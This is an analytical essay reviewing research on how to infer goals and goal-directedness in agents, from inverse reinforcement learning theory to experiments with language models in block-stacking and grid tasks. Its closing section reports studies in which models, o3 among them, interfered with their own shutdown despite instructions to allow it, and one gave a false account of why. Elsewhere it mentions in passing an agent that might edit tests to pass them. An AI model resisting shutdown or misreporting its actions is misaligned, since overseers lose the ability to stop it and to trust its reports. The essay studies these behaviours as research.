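MacDermott and colleagues tested a simulated agent that had to cross a grid of 40 squares to a goal in one corner without going over a cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to four, and at each size they scored how strongly the best policy's behaviour suggested it was pursuing a given goal. The score for the actual goal roughly halved, from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies now did well and success was therefore weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. But the highest score for *any* goal defined by squares stayed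 between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares. A goal made up of only those squares fitted its route just as well and was harder to reach by accident, so it scored higher than the goal the policy was designed to achieve.

The final objection involves two mice. Each smells the cheese, observes the other's decision and moves at the same time. Each decision then depends on the other, which creates a loop that this kind of causal model does not allow. If the mice are racing for the cheese, a mouse that sees its rival walk away has to work out whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Methods exist for analysing such situations, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

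The definition doesn't cover this case as described. One could remove the loop by letting each mouse see only the other's *previous* move, and then treat the second mouse as part of the first one's surroundings. The resulting score would apply only to a race against that particular rival.

Rajcic and Søgaard, who are equally critical of using probes to find goals, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, a score reflects only how well a formal model fits the system. MacDermott and colleagues nearly accept this when they describe the score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. But a score can depend on the observer's choices without being arbitrary. Once the observer has chosen to test whether the mouse is seeking cheese, the score depends on the mouse's behaviour, and a mouse that moves at random will score zero.

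### Three explanations of the same moves

A mouse that always moves towards the cheese gets the maximum score, but at least three explanations predict its moves perfectly.

| What the mouse wants | How it chooses | Cheese on the left | Cheese on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get cheese | It picks the best move for what it wants | Left | Right |
| To avoid cheese | It picks the worst move for what it wants | Left | Right |
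| Nothing | A fixed reflex turns it towards the smell | Left | Right |

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to recover a utility function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), one of the first papers in the field, deals with an agent that behaves optimally in an environment the observer understands. Even under these generous assumptions, many utility functions fit the same behaviour. A mouse that values cheese at 1 and everything else at 0 will act just like one that values them at 10 and 0, or at 101 and 100. These differences are harmless because the mouse's order of preference is the same. But the behaviour also fits a mouse that values all outcomes equally, since every policy is optimal for an indifferent agent. Early methods excluded indifference by choosing the utility function under which the observed policy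 beats the alternatives by the widest margin, but that criterion is an added assumption.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the requirement that the agent behaves optimally, since people often don't. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a utility function, *R*, and a *planner*, *p*, which turns the utility function into a policy. An explanation fits the observed policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. They assume that the observer knows the whole policy and exactly how the environment works, so the observer would learn nothing more by watching.

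They then prove that for any policy and any utility function, some planner produces that policy from that utility function. The proof needs only a planner that ignores the utility function and always produces the observed policy. The mouse with the reflex has a planner like this. The mouse that wants to avoid cheese has the reversed utility function, −*R* instead of *R*, and a planner that reverses it again before choosing a move, so the two reversals cancel out.

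This could matter in practice if someone built a machine to help an agent get what it wants. If the designers assume nothing about the agent's planner, then whatever the machine does, some utility function fits the agent's behaviour and makes the machine's result very bad. Under that function, the result falls short of the best possible one by at least half the largest shortfall that any machine could produce under any utility function.

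The least troubling rival explanation is perhaps that the mouse wants to avoid cheese. An interpretationist can dismiss it because a rational mouse that wanted to avoid cheese would not keep getting it. A representationalist can reply that a state which reliably causes the mouse to get cheese functions as a desire for cheese, even if we label it a desire to avoid cheese.

The same ambiguity is more serious when an agent might be only partly irrational. If a coding agent leaves one test failing, it may have wanted every test to pass and made a mistake, or it may be a better programmer than it appears and have wanted that test to fail. The reflex is also a serious rival explanation, because real animals have reflexes and a reflex would explain the behaviour without any goal.

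### What simplicity can and cannot settle

When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. By this measure, a sensible explanation and its reversed version are about equally simple, because a programmer can turn one into the other by adding two minus signs.

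The reflex explanation does at least as well. A program that contains a planner and a utility function can produce the agent's policy by applying the planner to the utility function, so the policy can't be much more complex than any explanation of it. The reflex explanation adds to the policy only the claim that the agent does this whatever it wants, so it must be close to the simplest explanation possible. The same is true of the explanation that the agent wants, at every moment, to do exactly what it does.

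These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, one in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. If someone designed a language that gave the sensible explanation a one-character name, that explanation would easily be the simplest.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is *more* complex than the reflex. They support this with examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what these people wanted would have to specify every such bias and its exact size. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so settling on one account requires information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

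The conjecture is less plausible for a simple agent with few biases. The form of the shortest program also matters. A complete list of the coding agent's responses would be enormous, so the shortest program that reproduced them might well calculate, after each test report, which command would be most likely to make the tests pass. Someone could still call the whole program a reflex, but it would contain the same calculation as the goal explanation.

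Simplicity can therefore count in favour of describing an agent's behaviour as the pursuit of an outcome, and against needlessly elaborate goals, such as wanting cheese only until next Tuesday. But showing that the agent itself carries out the calculation in the shortest program requires mechanistic evidence, because a different process could produce the same behaviour.

People nevertheless tend to agree about what other people want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn by observing behaviour, such as what counts as roughly rational. The two hope that a few such assumptions and enough data would be sufficient to infer the rest. It is less clear that assumptions that work for people would also work for language models, which learned to write like people in a very different way.

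### Redesigning the grid

An observer who can alter the environment can learn more about an agent's goal. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh studied this in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). As Armstrong and Mindermann report the result, the observer can identify the agent's utility function by seeing its optimal policy for every way the environment could work. Only the function's scale remains undetermined, which is harmless, as with the mouse that values cheese at 1 or at 10.

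In a hypothetical experiment, a mouse chooses between two paths through a grid. One leads to bread, and the other leads to cheddar with some probability and otherwise to nothing. The experimenter gradually raises the chance of cheddar. If the mouse switches to the second path when that chance reaches 0.6, and it values getting nothing at 0, then it values bread 0.6 times as much as cheddar. The experimenter could use other grids to compare how much the mouse values eating the cheese at once and keeping it for later.

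*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the strong assumptions on which the result depends. The agent must be able to observe its whole environment, maximise its utility without error and generalise perfectly to new environments. The observer must be free to design those environments and test the agent in them. Arghal and colleagues think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for language-model agents. When such an agent does something unexpected in a new environment, it may have a different goal from the one the observer had in mind, or it may have misunderstood the environment.

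Amin and Singh assume that the agent behaves optimally, which rules out the reversed planner, so their result is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's. Without that assumption, observing the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily remove the ambiguity.

Testing the mouse in new environments is still very useful for ruling out realistic reflexes. Suppose the experimenter puts a glass wall in front of the cheese and leaves a way round it. A mouse that merely turns towards the smell will keep bumping into the glass, while one that wants the cheese and can find its way around the grid will take the detour. To pass every such test by reflex, a mouse would need a suitable response for each layout, and it would then resemble Block's machine.

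### What a competent agent must know

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour and environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead infer the environment from the agent's behaviour and goal. They prove that a sufficiently competent and general agent must contain a *world model*, by which they mean estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

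The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other and to observe everything relevant. The probability that an action leads from one state to another must not change over time. The agent receives a goal as an input and always chooses the same action given the same history and goal. A goal may be a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works inside or how it learned.

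Under these conditions, the agent's choices are enough to estimate each probability *P* in the environment with an error of at most

√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

If an action works half the time, the agent can handle sequences of 101 sub-goals, and its failure rate is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075. This maximum falls as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer sequences.

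The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a door opens with some fixed probability when the mouse pushes it. The observer asks the mouse to push the door 100 times and achieve one of two results, either at most *r* openings or more than *r*. The mouse must show with its first move which result it is aiming for. When *r* is 10, a competent mouse will probably choose more than 10, and when *r* is 90 it will probably choose at most 90. If it switches when *r* reaches about 70, the door opens about 70% of the time. The observer can work this out without seeing anyone push the door, so the information must already be in the mouse's policy.

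The result doesn't extend to agents whose goals concern only the immediate outcome of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this type need not contain any information about how likely each action is to succeed, as long as it picks the best one. The mouse with a single choice between left and right could therefore be perfect at getting cheese without any world model.

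Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, yet the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that cannot observe everything and to agents that choose partly at random. For the latter, the failure rate must be below one half and the estimates are less accurate. Cifuentes also showed that competence at a much smaller range of goals is enough.

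The theorem weakens the idea that an agent could be highly competent through habits alone, with no information about how the world works. Any habits good enough to meet the theorem's conditions would contain that information. Richens and colleagues note that they have proved that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A complete list like Block's would also contain a world model in this sense, because its programmers would have put their knowledge of the world into the stored replies.

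The theorem is less useful for deciding whether an agent has goals, because it assumes that the agent pursues whatever goal it is given. It does give researchers a reason to examine a neural network's activations. The network's policy depends on these activations, so if the network meets the theorem's conditions, they must contain the world model too.

### Predicting choices in a new setting

Knowing an agent's goal would be especially useful if it let people predict what the agent will do somewhere it has never been. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate the limits of such predictions. They assume that the agent has a world model and chooses whatever it expects to produce the most utility. They also assume that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it.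 The observer must be able to see how much utility each outcome has, and must have data on the effects of every available decision.

Their main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B, to make as many patients healthy as possible. In the original population, two-fifths of the patients have a certain blood pressure. Treatment A makes all of these patients healthy, and treatment B makes half of them healthy. A hospital wants to use the system for patients who take a second drug that gives them all this blood pressure.

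The data don't show how the other three-fifths would respond to the treatments at this new level. In one world model that fits the data perfectly, treatment A would make 80% of all patients healthy and treatment B 20%. In another, treatment A would make 40% healthy and treatment B 80%. The system might have learned either model, so the observer cannot tell which treatment it will prefer.

The data do limit the possible difference between the treatments' success rates, measured as A's rate minus B's. Treatment A looks worst if it would help none of the remaining three-fifths and treatment B would help them all. A's success rate would then be 0.4 and B's would be 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, a difference of −0.4. In the opposite case, the difference is (0.4 + 0.6) − 0.2 = 0.8. Without any data, the range would be −1 to 1. The observer could rule out a treatment only if the whole range lay on one side of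 zero.

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision in this way. Ruling one out is easier when the new situation was already common in the original environment, and observing an agent in several environments narrows the range. If the observer and the system both have only the information that *something* about the patients' blood pressure will be different, the observer can't rule out any decision.

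The range also widens if the assumptions are only roughly true. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the system's model to be slightly inaccurate, the lower limit for treatment A fell from −0.4 to −0.55. They also considered a system that has learned to pursue something *similar* to patients' health. If the system's target is met at least 90% of the time when a patient is healthy, the lower limit is −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the target relates to health, they can learn nothing from the system's behaviour about what it will do in the new setting.

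The coding agent's programmer faces a similar problem if fixing the program and getting the tests to pass nearly always went together during training. The programmer then can't tell from the agent's past success which of the two it will pursue once it can edit the tests.

### Fitting utility functions to language models

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) made language models choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted utility functions to their choices. Forced choices are hard to interpret because a model has to answer even if it has no preference. Richens and colleagues note that it may be possible to assign a utility function even to an agent that acts at random, so finding one shows little by itself. The main objections concern stability. If a model tends to pick whichever option comes first, its answers reflect the layout of the question. If its choices change when someone rewords the outcomes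 or asks it to play a different character, the fitted function may describe only one character's answers to one questionnaire. A more convincing test would fit the function to one set of questions and use it to predict the model's answers to reworded and reordered ones. Researchers could then check whether the function also predicts what the model does as an agent when reaching its supposedly preferred outcome takes several steps.

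## Language models stacking blocks and crossing grids

If a coding agent leaves one test failing, it may have been unable to find the fault, or it may not have been trying to pass every test. MacDermott and colleagues' score can be low in either case. Two groups of researchers have tried to tell these explanations apart in language models. One measured the models' abilities separately, and the other examined a model's activations for signs that it had misunderstood its surroundings.

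### What a model could have achieved

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) asked models to build towers from three, four or five blocks. The blocks existed only as text. A model typed a command, such as one to pick up block A, and the software returned the result. Each block was between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In some tasks the models had to measure the blocks themselves, and the readings varied randomly by about 10%. The researchers told the models that repeated measurements would improve their estimates and that they could take as many as they liked.

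Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". This makes it a matter of degree, which they measure as

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (achievable − random).

Here, *actual* is the model's average result on a task, *random* is the average result of acting at random, and *achievable* is the average result the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. A model scores 0 if it does no better than chance and 1 if it makes full use of its abilities, even if those abilities are poor and it performs the task badly.

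To estimate the achievable result, the researchers tested each ability on its own.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, so that the lower one is as tall as possible, and state the answer | Thinking of arrangements, calculating their heights, choosing the best |
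| Plan and execute | Find the best two towers and build them | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Measure the blocks, find the best two towers and build them | All five |

In one published run of the plan-and-execute task, the blocks were 8.86, 8.17 and 5.10 centimetres tall. The lower tower is always the block that stands alone, so its height averages 7.38 centimetres when the arrangement is chosen at random.

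Suppose that a model always finds the best arrangement when that is its only task. When told to build a particular arrangement, it succeeds 80% of the time, and otherwise builds one of the other two, which average 6.64. Its achievable result is

(0.8 × 8.86) + (0.2 × 6.64) ≈ 8.42.

If it builds the best towers in only 60% of its attempts at the whole task, its actual result is

(0.6 × 8.86) + (0.4 × 6.64) ≈ 7.97.

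Its goal-directedness is then (7.97 − 7.38) / (8.42 − 7.38) ≈ 0.57. The success rates in this example are invented. Everitt and colleagues instead ran 10,000 simulations for each task, drawing errors at random from those the model had made in the separate tests.

In the published run, the model correctly worked out that the tallest block should stand alone. It then stacked the tallest block on the middle one, left the shortest alone and declared the task finished. The software is designed to alter a fifth of all commands in this task, but the model had already recovered from the only alteration before its mistake. A single run doesn't show whether the model was bad at building or just careless. But if the same model nearly always builds the right towers when told which ones to build, inability is a less likely explanation.

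### Which models fell short

In the spring of 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, all much weaker than today's: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo; Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku; and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Most did not make full use of their abilities. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, for example, were almost perfect at building a given arrangement, but no better than the other models when they also had to choose the arrangement themselves. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest to full goal-directedness. *GDM paper*, an online discussion of the study, puts both above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, which leaves little room for the measure to distinguish newer models.

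The clearest shortfall was in measuring. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Taking fewer measurements can be reasonable, because finding the two tallest blocks doesn't require knowing every height exactly. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured two promising blocks four times each and the other two once each, and it built the best possible tower. But most models measured too little and built worse towers than their measuring ability allowed. In another run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, then built a poor arrangement without taking them.

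Everitt and colleagues tested whether the Gemini models measured worse because the conversation grew longer. They led the models through the measurements one block at a time, in a single conversation, before asking them to build. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the same work themselves, so the length of the conversation was not the main cause.

This check doesn't rule out that a model lacks the ability to decide well when it has measured enough. A model led through the steps doesn't have to make that decision, and none of the separate tests measured this ability within a larger task. Everitt and colleagues say that the models nearly always had the right general approach, but in three of the four tasks the researchers had to add a hint that the first arrangement a model thought of might not be the best.

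The effect of encouragement is better evidence that models had abilities they weren't using, because encouragement contains no information about how to measure blocks. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of what its separate results predicted.

The score measures how fully a model pursues the goal in its instructions, so a model could also score badly because it is pursuing a competing goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. The score also can't reveal a model that holds back in every test. If a model measured blocks carelessly even when measuring was its only task, the researchers would underestimate its ability, and its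 score would be too high.

Conversely, a high score doesn't show that a system has a goal. A short script that measures every block ten times and stacks the two tallest would score about 1, because it works equally well alone and as part of a larger task. Block's machine would too, given a suitable list. The score measures how much of a system's ability goes into achieving the goal in its instructions, on the assumption that the system could be pursuing that goal.

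### When persistence is not pursuit

Everitt and colleagues also tried a more traditional test of motivation. They asked models to build a tower of 15 blocks that collapsed once it reached a certain height, and recorded whether the models started again. Apart from the Gemini models, those with higher scores tended to rebuild more.

Rebuilding may be a sign of determination, but a model can also repeat an action for other reasons. When the task was to estimate a block's height, some of the weaker models got stuck repeating the same command. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell this apart from deliberate effort by counting measurements.

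*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) describes agents that searched for information to answer questions, and kept searching even when this worked against the goal. The agents were good at recognising useless search results. Yet after judging five results in a row useless, a small model called Qwen3-8B stopped searching and answered on only 1 of 292 questions. For models of about this size, answering at that point would have succeeded 15–17% of the time, while continuing succeeded at most 7% of the time. Like Adams's highly trained rats, which kept pressing for food they had learned to dislike, the agents had the relevant knowledge but didn't act on it.

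### Crossing a grid

Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, a simpler task. A text grid showed walls, open squares, a goal marked G and the agent's position, marked A. They told the model to reach G in as few steps as possible. Before each move, it saw the whole grid, wrote its reasoning and then chose up, down, left or right.

Arghal and colleagues showed the model the whole grid because failures in trials with partly hidden grids had been too hard to interpret. In those trials, even GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, retraced its steps needlessly and headed for dead ends it had already seen. The researchers could not tell whether such agents were unable to find the goal or were not pursuing it.

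GPT-OSS-20B did well on easy grids when the whole grid was visible. On 7 by 7 grids, 97.3% of its moves lay on a shortest route to the goal, compared with 78.7% on 15 by 15 grids. It made no mistakes on grids without inner walls, but only 66.6% of its moves in mazes were right.

The researchers then rotated 300 grids, reflected them, exchanged their rows and columns, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to how often the agent reached the goal or how many of its moves were correct. This is good evidence against habits tied to a direction, such as a tendency to move right. It doesn't exclude a rule such as "step towards G unless a wall is in the way", which works equally well on a rotated grid. That rule would also perform perfectly on an open grid and poorly in a maze, much as the agent did.

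A locked door is a better test of whether the agent is just following a rule to step towards G, because an agent following that rule would fail whenever the key lay in another direction. In one set of 100 runs, the agent had to collect a key before it could pass a door on the way to G. It succeeded every time, and 98.7% of its moves were right.

The agent handled useless keys less well. When the researchers left a key in the grid but removed the door, the agent still reached G in 98.9% of runs, but it collected the key in 17% of them. It made few wrong moves, and 75% of those took it closer to the key. Every step takes the agent either closer to the key or further from it, so chance would produce roughly half. In another test, the grid had two equally short routes to G, one with a useless key on it. The agent took the route with the key in 67.3% of runs, where an indifferent agent would take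 it about half the time. It reached G in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without a key, but with about 100 runs of each kind, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from descriptions of games to associate keys with progress. A simpler possibility is that the agent was following advice that no longer applied, since the instructions in these tests explained that keys open doors and that the agent must pick up a key before it can open one. The researchers could test this by deleting that part of the instructions or by marking the key with a meaningless symbol. Whichever explanation is right, a purely behavioural experiment showed that something other than the shortest route to G was influencing the agent.

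A more drastic experiment removes the goal from the instructions. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) stopped agents partway through tasks in simulated households, science experiments and online shops, and replaced each task's description with "xxxx". The agents' earlier actions stayed visible, but their earlier reasoning was deleted. In some responses, the agent noted that the task was missing and kept acting anyway. An agent might reasonably guess the task from its earlier actions, but its next action is then poor evidence that it is pursuing the goal it was given. The equivalent test on the grid would be to delete the sentence telling the agent to reach G. If the agent still went there, it might be doing what characters in maze puzzles usually do.

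### Reading the agent's map

Arghal and colleagues suspected that some wrong moves came from the model having a mistaken picture of the grid. An agent that thinks G is on its left will go left, which is a sensible way to pursue G even if G is on the right. To find out how the model pictured the grid, they trained probes on its activations at the end of the prompt, just before it began to reason. A probe took these activations and the coordinates of one square, and classified the square as wall, open space, agent or goal. Doing this for every square produced a map.

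The best probe was a small neural network, which labelled between 69% and 75% of squares correctly, depending on grid size. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, labelled at most 39.1% correctly. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the grid in a complicated way.

The figure of about 70% means little without a comparison. In the paper's example of an 11 by 11 grid, a map with walls round the edge and nothing inside would label 106 of the 121 squares correctly, or 88%. The probe did worse because the researchers had trained it on extra examples of the rarer labels, so it marked several squares near the agent as "agent" and several near the goal as "goal".

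The probe's results for the locations of the agent and the goal are much stronger evidence. On 7 by 7 grids, its best guess was right 83% of the time for the agent and 80% for the goal. On 15 by 15 grids, these figures fell to 40% and 20%, but such a grid has 169 squares inside its outer wall, so a random guess would be right less than 1% of the time. Even on these larger grids, the probe's best guesses were on average less than two squares off.

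The activations therefore carry approximate information about where G is, but an agent told to *avoid* G would need the same information. To find a state that represents what the agent is trying to reach, researchers could keep the grid the same and change only the instruction, sending the agent to G in one version and to another marked square in the other. A state that represented whichever square the agent was sent to would be a much better candidate for a goal than one that always represented the location of G.

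Arghal and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the agent's next ten moves. The probe predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations recorded before the model reasoned, and 66.5% of the time from activations recorded afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. The later activations may only reflect a move the model had already chosen in its written reasoning. The earlier activations were more useful for predicting longer sequences, and the probe got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would do so about 0.1% of the time, but routes often continue in the same direction, so a probe that guessed one direction and repeated it would also beat chance. A stronger test is to change a suspected plan and see whether the behaviour changes with it, as researchers have done with a model writing rhymes.

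### Do wrong maps explain wrong moves?

For every move, the researchers worked out which moves would have been best if the decoded map had been accurate. Averaged across the five grid sizes, 57.9% of the agent's wrong moves were among those best moves. Arghal and colleagues infer that many of the agent's failures came from inaccurate representations of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

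A random map would also explain many of the wrong moves. On an open grid, two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal. If the agent and goal were placed at random on an open 11 by 11 grid, any given move would be right about 45% of the time. In a maze only one move is right, so the figure would be 25%. The decoded maps explained 88.4% of wrong moves on the most open grids where the agent made any, which is well above chance, and 37.4% in mazes. The maze result is less convincing because the probe often missed walls, so a decoded maze may have more than one good move, which would raise the chance figure above 25%.

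A fairer comparison would take the true grid and shift the agent and the goal by random errors as large as the probe's. Suppose G is directly above the agent, and the agent wrongly goes left. If the probe places G one square too far to the left, going left counts as correct on the decoded map, whether or not the model also misplaced G. Arghal and colleagues report no baseline of this kind, so it is unclear how much of the 57.9% reflects the model's errors and how much the probe's.

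Looking only at wrong moves is also misleading, because these are by definition the moves that the true grid fails to explain. When Arghal and colleagues counted all moves and grouped them by grid size or wall density, the true grid predicted the agent's moves better than the decoded map in 10 of 11 groups. On 11 by 11 grids, about 84 of every 100 moves were right on the true grid and 77 on the decoded map. About 12 of the 16 wrong moves were right on the decoded map. That leaves roughly 65 moves that were right on both and 19 that were right only on the true grid, compared with the 12 that were right only on the decoded map.

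Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 86.6% were right on the true grid when the grids were 7 by 7, and 61.1% when they were 15 by 15. If the agent's wrong moves show that it was acting on a wrong map, then by the same reasoning these moves would show that it was acting on an accurate one.

Arghal and colleagues attribute the decoded map's poorer performance to how they read it. They reduced a blurred region to a single square, which threw away information. When they allowed several possible locations for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps fitted the moves better than the true grid did. But allowing more locations makes any move easier to fit, so this result should be compared with the fit from locations chosen at random near the true ones.

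More likely, the model doesn't depend on the map the probe decoded. The probe used activations from one layer at the last few tokens of the prompt. While reasoning, the model can use again what it computed from the text of the grid, which is accurate. The decoded map may be a rough summary that has little effect on which move the model chooses.

### Changing the activations

Interventions could settle whether the agent uses this map. Arghal and colleagues took pairs of 7 by 7 grids in which the agent or the goal was in a different place, so the best move differed. They copied activations from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other. Copying activations from a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying them from all layers at once did change it, when they were copied at the grid's tokens or at the last token before the move.

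Neither result shows that the decoded map guides the agent. Replacing every layer's activations at the grid's tokens is almost the same as giving the model a different grid to read, and doing it just before the move may only insert a decision that the model has already made. Intervening on a single layer failed to change the move, but the agent may still use the map, because other layers may hold copies of the same information. The experiment on verb agreement was more informative, because erasing one specific piece of information damaged the ability that depended on it.

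Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied the same model on a 9 by 9 grid with a key and a door, and found failures that a wrong map doesn't explain. They used probes and also asked the model questions about the grid. In three cases where the agent walked into a wall, the model correctly answered that the way was blocked. These cases were chosen as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how common this is, but a larger analysis supports the same conclusion. The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at many points, asked it six questions about the current state of the grid and made it choose a move. Its preferred move changed 682 times, and only 14 of those changes coincided with any answer changing from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

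Changing the model's written reasoning affected its moves far more than editing its activations did. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model reasoning that it had written at a different point in the task, it usually chose the move that suited that other point. Adding a sentence that said its second-choice move was correct also usually changed its choice, even when it had been at least 95% certain of another move. Pushing its activations towards a particular move succeeded 3.6% of the time, exactly as often as pushing them in a random direction.

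An agent that correctly reports a wall and still walks into it may understand the grid and have the goal of reaching G, but fail to turn that knowledge and goal into the right move. This makes it harder to tell whether an agent lacks an ability or a goal. It seems reasonable to call this failure an inability, but testing the agent's knowledge wouldn't reveal it.

### What the internal evidence added

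Arghal and colleagues conclude that behaviour alone is not enough to determine whether an agent is goal-directed. They had a good argument for this before training any probes, since a wrong move can come from a wrong belief as easily as from a missing goal. Their probes show that the model's activations contain rough information about where the agent and the goal are, and some information about the next few moves. These results, like the behaviour, are compatible with goal-directedness, but they do not identify a state that represents reaching G and helps to cause the moves, which is what a representationalist would need.

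The probes did suggest that the agent makes wrong moves because it is mistaken about its own position or the goal's, and a behavioural experiment could test this. The prompt numbers the rows and columns but leaves the model to work out where the agent (A) and the goal (G) are. Researchers could add a sentence giving both positions. If the explanation is right, most of the wrong moves should disappear. If they persist, the cause is more likely to be how the agent plans a route or turns what it knows into a move.

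## Language models that interfered with their own shutdown

In the grid experiments, researchers tested whether an agent was pursuing a goal they had given it. Some models have also taken effective steps towards an outcome that nobody requested. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade Research (2025) gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, each model received a notice that the computer it was running on would shut down. In 79 of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown mechanism, apparently so that it could finish the problems.

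Palisade then told the models to allow the shutdown. Three of them, all from OpenAI, still interfered in some runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied with this instruction. Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never interfered, even without it. Palisade later tested 13 models. According to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and answered further questions in 88–95% of runs.

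### Four explanations

Theorists had predicted for decades that capable systems would resist shutdown, because a system can't achieve most goals once it's switched off. So the models may have had a goal of self-preservation. But their only goal may have been to finish the problems, and they may have treated the shutdown as an obstacle, as the coding agent treats a missing library. They may have failed to determine whether solving the problems or allowing the shutdown had priority. Or they may have been playing a role familiar from the many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off.

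The models' own explanations are little help in working out why they interfered. They often wrote that they needed to finish the task, but one wrote that it had followed instructions to override the shutdown, when it had been instructed to allow the shutdown.

The explanations make different predictions about what happens when the circumstances change.

| Explanation | Shutdown comes after the last problem | Instructions put shutdown first | Shutdown is permanent |
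|---|---|---|---|
| The model wants to keep running | Interferes | Interferes, unless the goal is weak | Interferes more |
| It wants to finish the problems | Complies | Interferes, unless the goal is weak | No change |
| It is unsure which instruction has priority | Complies | Complies | No change |
| It is playing a machine from fiction | Unclear | Unclear | Probably interferes more |

Palisade tried more than a hundred variations. In one, it warned the models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Every model tested this way interfered substantially more often. This fits both self-preservation and the fictional role, and Palisade thought the models had probably recognised such a dramatic warning as fiction. Asking the models to let "the machine", rather than "yourself", shut down reduced interference in o3 but not in the others.

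Clearer instructions only partly reduced the interference. OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs when told to allow it even if the task was unfinished. Palisade also moved the instruction into the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. OpenAI trains its models to give these priority. The move increased the interference, though it should have reduced it if the models had merely been unsure which instruction took priority.

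### Making the priority explicit

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, tested the same explanations at Google DeepMind. In their version of the experiment, asking for the next problem would trigger the shutdown. They ran it 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro under each set of instructions. When the model had no advance warning, 7% of runs counted as compliant. This figure isn't comparable with Palisade's, because they counted anything other than immediately asking for the next problem as non-compliance, even if the model was just trying to save its answers.

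Compliance rose to 84% when the researchers warned the model in its instructions that a shutdown might come and told it to comply. It reached 100% when they also said that complying took precedence over everything else. In that final version, they also told the model to keep asking for the next problem, because it had sometimes done nothing, thinking that this was how to accept the shutdown. Some of the last improvement may therefore have come from explaining how to comply.

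With these clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini never tried to avoid the shutdown in 500 runs. None of the three models resisted when told that a newer model would replace them and that they would be wiped. When the researchers went back to the original instructions but sent the shutdown request after the model had submitted its answers, all three models complied every time.

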